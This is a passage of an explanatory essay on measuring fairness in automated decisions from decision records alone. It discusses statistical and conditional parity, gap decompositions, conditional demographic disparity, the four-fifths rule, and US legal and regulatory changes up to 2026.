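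Dwork and colleagues themselves blame the firm's mistake over finance graduates on ignoring group membership. If the firm had known about the two cultures, it could have hired the minority's engineers and the majority's finance graduates, gaining 40 talented people from each group while keeping parity.

To address the self-fulfilling prophecy, Dwork and colleagues suggest combining parity with a measure of how similar people are. Their method matches each minority member with similar majority members, spreads the matches evenly across the whole majority, and gives each minority member the same chances as their matches. A firm could then no longer reject the strongest women while accepting the strongest men. But a decision-only audit usually has no better measure of similarity than column L.

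Because of subset targeting, an auditor needs to check smaller groups. But no useful system could achieve parity for every conceivable group, since the people it rejects are themselves a group with a selection rate of zero. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which groups to check.

Perhaps the best reply is another example from Dwork and colleagues' paper. Their preferred criterion is that similar people should be treated similarly. They imagine a minority that makes up 10% of the population, with 90% of its members in a low-credit category alongside an equal number of people from the majority. A hostile lender could show everyone in that category an advert designed to drive them away. This would satisfy the criterion, but the lender would lose 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. Comparing selection rates would reveal the disparity.

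### When published guidance recommends parity

In their survey, Makhlouf and colleagues consider statistical parity suitable when the labels are unreliable, or when a law or an organisation's own policy requires equal rates. They also consider it suitable for decisions where everyone would prefer the same result, such as getting a job or avoiding arrest, provided that nothing else is relevant to the decision. If something else is relevant, they recommend conditional statistical parity.

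They advise against statistical parity when reliable outcome labels exist, or when base rates differ between groups, so that even a perfect predictor would fail the test. They also call it meaningless to demand equal rates of positive predictions for disease or child maltreatment.

Their example of the problem with base rates is less convincing. Software selects 6 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men for an engineering job. Four of the women are qualified, but the software rejects two of them. This happened because the software ranked the women badly, not because of parity, which left six places for the four qualified women.

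*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) warns that imposing parity may discriminate against qualified candidates when other characteristics justify the gap between groups and aren't just proxies for the protected one. Hertweck and colleagues consider a more general rule, that parity is right if and only if the differences between groups come from injustice or faulty measurement. They reject it after finding two counterexamples, and conclude that the origin of the differences is not enough to determine whether parity is right.

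Most of this advice concerns whether to force a system to equalise its selection rates. Measuring the rates doesn't require anyone to equalise them, and the objections to measuring are much weaker. The harder problem is that the advice depends on whether base rates differ, which an auditor can't determine from decision records alone.

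## The case for comparing people in like circumstances: conditional statistical parity

The delivery company's software selects 60% of driving licence holders and 20% of everyone else, regardless of sex. Women's overall selection rate is 20 points lower than men's because fewer women hold a licence. Whether this gap looks unfair depends largely on whether one considers a licence a legitimate factor in selection. Conditional statistical parity requires equal selection rates for men and women only among people who share the same legitimate factors. If the auditor accepts the licence as one, the software passes this test, even though it fails statistical parity.

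Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, define the criterion for courts that decide whether to detain defendants before trial:

E[d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X)] = E[d(X) | ℓ(X)]

X is everything the decision maker can see about a person, such as age, race and criminal record. The decision rule d turns X into a probability of detention between 0 and 1, and a deterministic rule gives only 0s and 1s. g(X) is the person's group, and ℓ(X) is the legitimate factors, such as the number of prior convictions. E is the average over everyone who shares the values after the bar. So among defendants with, say, two prior convictions, the courts must detain the same share of each racial group. For the delivery company, g(X) is sex (A), ℓ(X) is the licence (L), and the averages are selection rates. People who share a value of L form a stratum.

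Equalised odds has the same form with Y in place of L, as Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) point out in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*. The algebra carries over too. When conditional statistical parity holds for one yes-or-no factor, the overall gap is the product of two differences:

s(men) − s(women) = (rate with licence − rate without) × (men's licence share − women's licence share)

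For the delivery company, this is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Both kinds of parity can hold at once only if men and women are equally likely to have a licence, or if having a licence doesn't affect selection.

### Splitting a gap into explained and unexplained parts

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) brought this idea into machine learning in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*. They objected that existing methods for removing discrimination from a model, which aimed at equal selection rates, could discriminate in the other direction. In the Adult census data, women worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. If a model assigned both sexes the same average income, men would receive less than women for the same hours.

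They therefore split the gap into an "explainable" part and a "bad" part. Their longer version, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013), has "illegal" in place of "bad". Both words claim more than arithmetic can establish, and "unexplained" is safer. The explained part is the gap that would remain if men and women in the same stratum had the same selection rate r(l):

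explained = Σ r(l) × [P(L = l | man) − P(L = l | woman)]

The delivery company already selects men and women at the same rate in each stratum, so r is 60% with a licence and 20% without:

0.6 × (0.8 − 0.3) + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.7) = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

The licence accounts for the whole 20-point gap and nothing is left unexplained.

When the rates within a stratum differ, somebody has to choose r. Žliobaitė and colleagues use a fictitious university with two programmes:

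| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 120 | 50 | 70 | 360 |
| Acceptance rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

The university accepts 41% of men and 19% of women, a gap of 22 points. To find how much of the gap is explained by choice of programme, Žliobaitė and colleagues take the midpoint of the male and female acceptance rates in each programme, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. This gives an explained part of 12 points, because more women apply to medicine, which is harder to get into. The other 10 points match the gap between men and women within each programme.

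Using each programme's actual acceptance rate instead, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would shrink the unexplained part from 10 points to 6.4, but it would count some of the discrimination as an explanation. Medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the programme treats worse. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind: when the unexplained gap is uniform, a reference that pools the two groups always leaves a smaller unexplained part than the other standard choices.

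Economists call this method the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. They have used it to study wage gaps since the 1970s and have long known that its results depend on the choice of reference rates. Suppose the delivery company's software still selected 60% of men with a licence and 20% of men without one, but selected 70% of women with a licence and 10% of women without one. Its overall selection rate for women would be 28%, 24 percentage points below the rate for men.

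| Reference rates | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Men's (60% and 20%) | 20 points | 4 points against women |
| Women's (70% and 10%) | 30 points | 6 points in women's favour |
| Midpoint (65% and 15%) | 25 points | 1 point in women's favour |

Two correct calculations can lead to opposite conclusions about which group loses out. If the software treated women as it treats men, it would select 32% of them instead of 28%, so women seem to lose out. If it treated men as it treats women, it would select 58% of them instead of 52%, so men seem to lose out.

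This happens with real data too. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, decomposed the difference between men's and women's death rates in 139 subsets of an intensive-care data set, some of them overlapping. With linear regression, switching the reference group reversed the sign of the explained or unexplained part in 27 subsets, but the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model, the sign reversed in 76 subsets, and the reversal was significant in 19. The problem can remain even with a better model or more data.

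Quintero and colleagues advise analysts always to report both directions. They also warn against averaging the two, because a positive and a negative figure offset each other. That warning applies to the midpoint that Žliobaitė and colleagues chose, which is only 1 point in the table above, although the software treats men and women differently in both strata.

### Equal overall rates with a gap in every stratum

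An audit that looks only at overall rates can also miss a gap. Suppose the delivery company's software selected 80% of women with a licence and 40% of women without one, and treated men as before:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Men's rate minus women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a licence | 240 of 400 (60%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | −20 points |
| Without a licence | 20 of 100 (20%) | 140 of 350 (40%) | −20 points |
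| All applicants | 260 of 500 (52%) | 260 of 500 (52%) | 0 |

Statistical parity holds exactly, but a man's chances are 20 points lower than those of a woman with the same licence status. In the decomposition, the men's licences add 20 points to their chances and the unexplained part subtracts the same amount.

Ritov and colleagues conclude from such cases that neither criterion implies the other, though they think gaps rarely cancel like this in practice. Exact cancellation is surely rare by accident, but it is more likely if a company adjusts its system until the overall rates match, since this can close a gap without changing the licence requirement.

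Whether the table shows unfairness to men depends on whether the jobs need a licence. Someone who thinks that most of these jobs don't need one could see the higher rates for women as a correction, and would be content with the bottom row.

### One figure for many strata

Two strata fit in a small table, but an employer with forty job types needs a summary. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence for European discrimination cases. It compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the people rejected, within each stratum R:

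- A_R is the protected group's share of the people in stratum R who get the favourable decision.
- D_R is its share of the people in stratum R who get the unfavourable one.

There is a disparity against the group in any stratum where its share of the people rejected, D_R, is larger than its share of the people selected, A_R. At the delivery company, women are 27% of both the selected and the rejected licence holders. Among people without a licence, both shares are 78%. Wachter and colleagues average each share over the strata, weighted by the number of people in each stratum, which gives 50% for both shares at the company. Without conditioning on the licence, women are 38% of the people selected and 59% of those rejected.

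Their main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. Wachter and colleagues use published figures for six departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of admitted | Women's share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | 15% | 6% |
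| B | 313 of 520 (60%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 5% | 4% |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | 63% | 66% |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | 49% | 47% |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | 64% | 68% |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | 52% | 47% |
| All six | 1,158 of 2,651 (44%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) | 32% | 46% |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six departments but applied more often to the selective ones. After weighting by department, women make up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight advantage. This is a well-known case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups.

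Because the measure uses shares rather than rates, it can distort comparisons between departments. Men's and women's admission rates differ by 20 points in department A and by 1 point in department F, but the shares differ by 9 points in A and 5 points in F, which makes F look about half as unequal as A.

Shares and rates can disagree about which group is worse off. In the earlier variant, the delivery company's software selects 70% of women with a licence and 10% of women without one. The average gap in selection rates, weighted by all applicants, is 1 percentage point in women's favour. But conditional demographic disparity puts women at 45% of the selected and 48% of the rejected, a small disparity against them.

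Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, turn the measure into a ratio, always dividing the smaller share by the larger. A value of 1 means no disparity. This makes results easy to compare, but the ratio doesn't show which group is worse off.

Another approach is to measure the size of the gap in each stratum and ignore its direction, so that gaps in opposite directions can't cancel. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi et al., 2024) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one group's scores would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's. This is useful for systems that produce a score, since two groups can have the same average score but very different spreads. For a yes-or-no decision, the distance is the absolute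 difference in selection rates.

The auditor still has to combine the gaps from the different strata into one number. A family of measures called ℓp raises each gap to a power p, takes the weighted average and takes the p-th root. Suppose a company has ten equally large strata, with no gap in nine of them and a 30-point gap in the tenth. With p = 1 the result is the plain average, 3 points. With p = 2 it is 9.5 points, and as p grows it approaches the largest gap, 30 points. A small p can therefore hide a large gap in a single stratum, but if p is large, the result can be determined by a stratum with only a handful of people in it.

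Wachter and colleagues intend their figures to inform judges, not to serve as a pass-or-fail test. They warn that an auditor who searches every combination of attributes will find some disparity by chance. They would examine a single stratum only if there was a convincing reason to suspect a disparity there before looking at the statistics.

### Small strata and continuous factors

Each extra legitimate factor divides the strata further, just as extra protected attributes divide the groups. Žliobaitė and colleagues note that if every person is unique, an audit finds no discrimination because there is nobody to compare anyone with. Ghassemi and colleagues restrict their definition to values of L that occur in both groups. This is sensible, but a company whose men all had a licence and whose women all lacked one would pass automatically.

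Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest grouping similar people instead of requiring exact matches. In an experiment on the Adult data, they used a clustering program to form between 5 and 16 groups. They first removed sex and the attributes most closely tied to it, such as marital status and occupation, so that the clusters wouldn't simply separate men from women.

Even a single continuous factor, such as income or years of experience, raises the same difficulty. The usual remedy is to divide the factor into bands. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues grouped defendants by number of prior convictions (none, one to three, or more than three) and law-school applicants into three bands by grades.

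Wide bands can show a gap between groups that the employer treats alike. Suppose an employer selects 20% of people with one year of driving experience and 60% of people with nine, regardless of sex. An auditor puts them all in one band for "under ten years". If three quarters of the men in that band have nine years and three quarters of the women have one, the selection rates are 50% for men and 30% for women. The 20-point gap arises only because the band mixes people with different amounts of experience. Wide bands can also hide a real gap if the group that the employer treats worse has more experience within each band.

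Narrow bands avoid this but hold fewer people, which makes real gaps harder to detect. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study bands that adapt to the data. One version sorts people by the factor and pairs neighbours. They prove that even with pairs, an auditor loses only a limited amount of statistical power, provided the decisions and the mix of groups change smoothly with the factor.

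Some such assumption is unavoidable. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, when the variables are continuous, a test that limits its false alarms in every possible case can't detect any violation better than chance. Hardly any two people have exactly the same income, so a finite data set can't rule out that an apparent sex difference is a very complicated effect of income. The result doesn't apply to a factor with a few fixed values, such as whether someone has a licence. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) notes that reliable tests exist for that case.

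It helps only partly to relax the requirement so that tests must control false alarms eventually, as the data grow. Sutherland (2026) shows in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that every such test still has violations it detects barely better than chance. But Sutherland also constructs one that, with enough data, detects any violation above a size chosen in advance, which is fairly good news for an auditor who cares about 20-point gaps and not minute ones.

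### Conditions for use

Conditional statistical parity suits decisions for which nobody has recorded correct answers but some differences between people are plainly relevant. In *Transparency Tools for Fairness in AI (Luskin)*, Chen, Shahverdi and colleagues (2020) recommend a version called "controlled fairness" for data labelled only with past decisions, such as New York police records of whom officers stopped and frisked. Their test filters the data, for example to college applicants with high grades and test scores, and compares groups' acceptance rates among the people left. The result covers only those people, so an auditor has to repeat the test on the rest to cover everyone.

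The choice of factors matters too, and *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) notes that the mathematics can't justify that choice. In the Adult data, the "relationship" column explains much of the income gap between men and women, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife". When a factor is a stand-in for sex, conditioning on it separates men from women, so the test can no longer compare them.

Each stratum must be narrow enough that the people in it are in similar circumstances, but large enough to contain a reasonable number from both groups. If the table of strata is short enough, an auditor should publish it with the number of people in each cell. If only a summary is practical, the auditor should report it with the overall gap and the largest gap in any sizeable stratum.

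The hardest condition to check is that the factors in L cover everything relevant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the most effective rule satisfying conditional statistical parity generally needs different risk thresholds for different groups, even among people with the same legitimate factors. Without the constraint, the most effective rule uses one threshold for everyone. A court could therefore apply the same risk threshold to all defendants and still fail the test, because defendants with the same number of convictions may differ in age or another predictor of violence.

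An unexplained gap is thus weaker evidence of discrimination when L leaves out something important, and an auditor without outcome labels can't measure how important the omitted factor is. The auditor can still ask the company what it thinks is missing. If the company replies that the men it selected had more driving experience, it can supply each of the 1,000 applicants' driving experience, and the auditor can recalculate the rates with that factor included.

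## The case for a ratio with a fixed threshold: the p%-rule

Neither kind of parity tells an auditor how large a gap to accept. The p%-rule does. It divides the lower selection rate by the higher and compares the result with a threshold chosen in advance. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, write it for two groups with selection rates s₁ and s₀:

min(s₁/s₀, s₀/s₁) ≥ p/100

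Because the formula takes the smaller of the two ratios, the auditor does not need to know beforehand which group is worse off. The delivery company's ratio is 32/52 = 61.5%, so its software fails at p = 80. At p = 100 the rule is the same as statistical parity.

The company could pass at 80% in several ways. It could still select 260 men but select 208 women instead of 160. It could keep its total of 420 and select 233 men and 187 women. Or it could still select 160 women but only 200 men, which would satisfy the rule without increasing the number of women selected.

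### Building the rule into a model

Zafar and colleagues wanted to train models to satisfy the rule, but found this hard to do directly. Their models separate applicants with a decision boundary. Each applicant has a signed distance from the boundary, positive on the side of the favourable decision and negative on the other. Training usually adjusts a model in small steps, each chosen to reduce its errors.

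The p%-rule gives little guidance on how to adjust a model during training because it depends only on which side of the decision boundary each person is. Most small adjustments move nobody across the boundary, so the ratio stays the same until somebody crosses, and then it jumps. The rule is also non-convex, so training can get stuck at a point where no small step helps even though a much better model exists.

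Zafar and colleagues therefore use a stand-in, the covariance between the protected attribute and the distance from the boundary:

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

N is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, z̄ is the average of z, and d(xᵢ) is person i's signed distance. With two groups, the covariance equals the difference between the men's and women's average distances, multiplied by the product of their shares of the applicants. It changes smoothly as the model changes. For a linear model it is convex, so a standard algorithm can find the most accurate model whose covariance lies between −c and c. Lowering c should raise the ratio. Training requires the protected attribute, but making decisions with the model does not.

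A second version instead minimizes the covariance while allowing the model's training loss, a measure of its errors, to exceed the lowest achievable by up to a set percentage. Zafar and colleagues designed it for employers who can justify some disparity by business needs but must keep it to a minimum.

The covariance can be zero even when the two sexes have different selection rates, because it depends on each group's average distance from the boundary, while the p%-rule depends on the share of each group selected. Suppose the selected men are all 1 unit above the boundary, the selected women are all 2.25 units above it, and everyone rejected is 1 unit below. With the delivery company's selection rates, the average distance is 0.04 for both sexes, so the covariance is zero, but the ratio is still 61.5%.

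Equal selection rates don't always bring the covariance close to zero in a large enough sample, although Zafar and colleagues state that they do. If a model selects half of each sex but puts the selected men further above the boundary than the selected women, the covariance can stay positive however large the sample. Their experiments suggest that the covariance is still a useful stand-in for the ratio, because it gave them fine control over fairness, often with a small loss of accuracy. A company that trains its software this way should calculate the ratio itself afterwards.

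### Where the 80% came from

The 80% figure comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required applicants to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination, covered such practices even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. This kind of discrimination is known as disparate impact.

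Officials then needed a way to tell which disparities were worth pursuing. California published the 80% test in its own hiring guidelines in 1972. Dan Biddle's handbook for employers, *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005), describes the test as the product of two compromises, and the number has no deeper derivation. Some of the state's advisers wanted 70% and others 90%. Some also wanted a proper statistical test, which the enforcement staff of the time could not have carried out.

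Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", another name for disparate impact. They can act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, and can overlook a larger one if it is based on small numbers. In official answers to questions in 1979, the agencies called the figure a "rule of thumb" and denied that it allowed 20% discrimination.

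Computer scientists dropped most of these qualifications when they took up the rule. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) define a data set as having disparate impact if the minority's selection rate is at most 80% of the majority's. They adopt this formula although they acknowledge that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", and they note that their definition ignores statistical significance. Zafar and colleagues, who cite Biddle for the 80% rule, replaced 80 with a variable p.

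The versions also differ in which groups they compare. Suppose an employer selects 40% of the majority, 50% of one minority and 36% of another. Feldman and colleagues would compare the second minority with the majority, and the employer would pass because the second minority's rate is 90% of the majority's. Under the Guidelines the employer would fail, because that rate is 72% of the highest group's.

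### Checking the data before any decisions exist

Feldman and colleagues also found a way to use the rule before a system has made any decisions. If a system selects many more men than women, someone could use its decisions to guess people's sex, by guessing that everyone selected is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. At the delivery company, this guess would be wrong for 32% of the women and 48% of the men. The average of these two error rates, called the balanced error rate, is 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

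They prove that whenever a system has disparate impact by their definition, some such guess has a balanced error rate of at most

1/2 − β/8

where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. With β at 32%, the limit is 46%. So if nobody could guess applicants' sex from their records with an error rate of 46% or less, no software that used only those records could select 32% of women and have disparate impact. An auditor could certify this without seeing the software.

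The delivery company's records would not qualify for the certificate. Guessing that every licence holder is a man and everyone else is a woman is wrong for 30% of the women and 20% of the men, a balanced error rate of 25%. This shows that the software could produce a large gap from these records, but it doesn't prove that the software is unfair.

The method is much weaker for selective employers. If β is 2%, the limit is 49.75%, which an auditor would struggle to tell from a coin toss. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the disadvantaged group and hiring few of them, which lowers β. That might defeat their certificate, but it would make the four-fifths rule itself harder to pass, because interviewing more people from that group without hiring more of them lowers the share of its interviewees who get a job, and so lowers the ratio.

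### What the ratio has in its favour

The main attraction of the p%-rule is that its tolerance is fixed before anyone sees the results. An auditor who tests for approximate statistical parity has to choose how many percentage points to allow, and a company that sets its own limit can pick one just above its own gap. The 80% threshold may be arbitrary, but it was already in use in 1978, long before anyone knew which companies it would favour.

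Some tolerance is necessary. Gail Heriot, a law professor who opposes disparate-impact liability, has promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can find a job qualification that made a difference in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and she has not had to pay. Heriot means this as an objection to the law, since it implies that almost any employer could be accused, but it is also a good argument for a rule that ignores small differences. The four-fifths rule would excuse many of the qualifications she has in mind, though not all, because the more groups an auditor compares, the more likely it is that one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest.

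A ratio also works better than a difference when a system selects few people. The company that selected 2% of men and 1% of women had a gap of only one percentage point, but a ratio of 50%.

Finally, employers and regulators have used the four-fifths rule for decades, so results are easier to compare across years and employers than if every auditor used a different measure.

### What 80% permits

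The gap that the rule permits is a fifth of the higher rate, so it shrinks as selection becomes more competitive:

| Higher selection rate | Lowest rate that passes | Permitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 18 points |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 20% | 16% | 4 points |
| 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2 points |

When selection rates are low, very few people can make the difference between passing and failing. If an employer takes 25 of 500 men, it passes with 20 of 500 women and fails with 19, a difference that could easily be chance. When selection rates are high, the rule permits gaps that look serious when measured by rejection rates. An employer that accepts 90% of men and 72% of women passes, although it rejects 10% of the men and 28% of the women.

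The verdict can therefore depend on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. Suppose a bank approves 98% of applicants from one group and 90% from another. The ratio of the approval rates is 92%, which passes comfortably. The refusal rates are 2% and 10%, and their ratio is 20%, which clearly fails. The difference between the groups is 8 percentage points in both cases.

The p%-rule is usually applied to the favourable result, which works well enough for jobs that most applicants don't get. When nearly everyone succeeds, the approval ratio hardly reflects differences in how often each group is refused. In the bank's case the ratio is 92%, but applicants from the second group are five times as likely to be refused, which I would hardly call a minor disparity.

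The result also depends on the stage of the process at which the ratio is calculated. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 80% of white candidates and 54% of black candidates had passed a written test for promotion to supervisor, a ratio of 68%, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The state then promoted 23% of the black candidates and 14% of the white ones, a ratio of 59%, which put white candidates below the threshold. The state argued that the final result excused the test, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the test had still shut out individual black candidates.

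Small gaps can also accumulate. If women pass an automated screening at 85% of the men's rate, and then pass the interviews at 85% of the men's rate, each stage meets an 80% threshold, but the women's overall rate is only 72% of the men's.

### New York City's disclosure law

New York City has a disclosure law based on these ratios. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates.

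The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, for each racial or ethnic category, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the formula is the one in the Uniform Guidelines:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

Many tools give each candidate a score instead. For these, the auditor first finds each category's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample:

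impact ratio = scoring rate of the category / scoring rate of the highest-scoring category

Neither formula needs outcome labels. The delivery company would publish an impact ratio of 1.00 for men and 0.615 for women. Doing so would meet its obligations under the law, which sets no minimum ratio, but other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The formula for scores has a weakness because employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. If a tool scores 500 men and 500 women and puts 250 of each above the median, its impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

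Reviews of the law's first years found little visible compliance. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. A missing report does not prove a violation, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer with a low ratio has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't, so the published ratios may well be better than typical ones.

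The city did little to find out. According to the New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the department responsible received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### The legal test and the numerical rule

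Failing the four-fifths rule has never been enough to break federal law. A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
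3. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

The ratio helps only with the first step, and even there it doesn't identify the cause. A woman suing the delivery company would have to point to the preference for licence holders. The company could defend that preference easily for jobs that involve driving, but much less easily for jobs in the depot.

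*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that the rule and the law can lead to very different conclusions. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam. Among candidates for lieutenant, 58% of white candidates and 32% of black candidates passed, a ratio of 54%. The city discarded the results, partly because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and white and Hispanic firefighters sued. The Supreme Court agreed that the pass rates were well below the 80% standard, but ruled that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was itself discrimination. The city had no strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had turned down an equally good alternative.

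The case is central to the current federal campaign against disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, with the aim of eliminating such liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

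In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. Its main argument is that they push employers towards quotas. An employer with a poor ratio can either justify its hiring methods or adjust its hiring by race until the ratio is acceptable, and the Guidelines make justification burdensome. For example, one kind of study of whether a test predicts job performance has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. The Office would presume that ordinary requirements such as aptitude tests are job-related, and would impose liability only for practices that are irrational or arbitrary.

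The worry about quotas is reasonable. The delivery company could reach 80% by replacing 27 men with 27 women, without checking whether its depot staff need to drive. But the Office's complaint is mostly about what an employer has to prove after a disparity is found, and one could relax those demands without changing the ratio. Under the opinion, statistics can be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

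Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that automated screening can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain, and that disparate-impact law forces employers to check whether a tool measures what the job requires. If the Office's presumption extended to such tools, employers would have much less reason to check this.

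Other agencies have followed the Office's opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis dates the change to 31 July and expects it to have a limited effect on private employers.

In October, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind "decades-old guidelines" on hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are almost certainly the Uniform Guidelines, since Constangy's *The Big Ten* lists a final rule to rescind them on the EEOC's regulatory agenda. No report of a rescission had appeared by early December 2026, so the Guidelines seem to remain formally in effect, though the agencies that wrote them have largely disowned them.

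Rescinding them would not repeal disparate-impact law, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The EEOC says its power to make binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule was always guidance. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the June opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable.

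For auditors, the more important change might be a separate EEOC proposal to rescind the recordkeeping requirements that go with the Guidelines. These requirements are one reason American employers collect data on applicants' sex and race. In June 2026, the government renewed its approval of them until June 2029, and DirectEmployers (2026) advises federal contractors to treat them as fully in effect. If the EEOC rescinds the requirements, some employers may stop collecting the data, and nobody will be able to calculate a ratio for those employers.

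On 7 August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law and some credit law, issued the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. In it, the FTC commits to stop bringing disparate-impact claims in any context, but says it will continue to pursue intentional discrimination in lending. A footnote lists the "4/5 Rule" among "suspect methodologies". It also lists Fisher's exact test, a standard way of calculating whether a difference could be due to chance, so the FTC seems to object to statistical evidence of disparities in general rather than to the crudeness of the 80% threshold. The statement does not override state or local laws such as New York City's.

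### Conditions for use

The p%-rule is most useful as a signal to look more closely, which is how the agencies described it in 1979. The auditor should choose the threshold, the comparison group and the stage of the process before calculating anything, and should publish the number of people and the selection rate for each group alongside the ratio. When most people receive the favourable decision, the auditor should also report the ratio of refusal rates.

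The groups need to be large enough that one or two decisions could not change the result from pass to fail or the reverse. If the auditor accepts a factor as legitimate, the report should also give the ratio within each stratum. At the delivery company, this ratio is 100% in both strata.

A pass needs to be interpreted as carefully as a failure, because the company could pass by rejecting 60 more men, and a company that accepts nearly everyone will almost always pass. Zafar and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where past decisions were biased, and warn that it may mislead where someone can tell which past decisions were right.

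## The case for waiting until outcomes are known

Zafar and colleagues' warning reflects a more general objection that a gap in selection rates is not evidence of unfairness until somebody knows whether the decisions were right. If the delivery company turned out to have selected exactly the applicants who would do the job well, the outcomes would explain the whole 20-point gap. Zafar and colleagues suggest that in such cases an auditor should check for "disparate mistreatment" by comparing how often the system is wrong about each group.

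Hardt and colleagues see two serious flaws in statistical parity. Even a perfect predictor can fail it, and an employer can satisfy it while choosing badly among female applicants, which can happen simply because the employer has little data about women.

They also estimated what parity costs a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and records of who later defaulted. Their imaginary lender makes money on anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting:

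| Lender's rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One score threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

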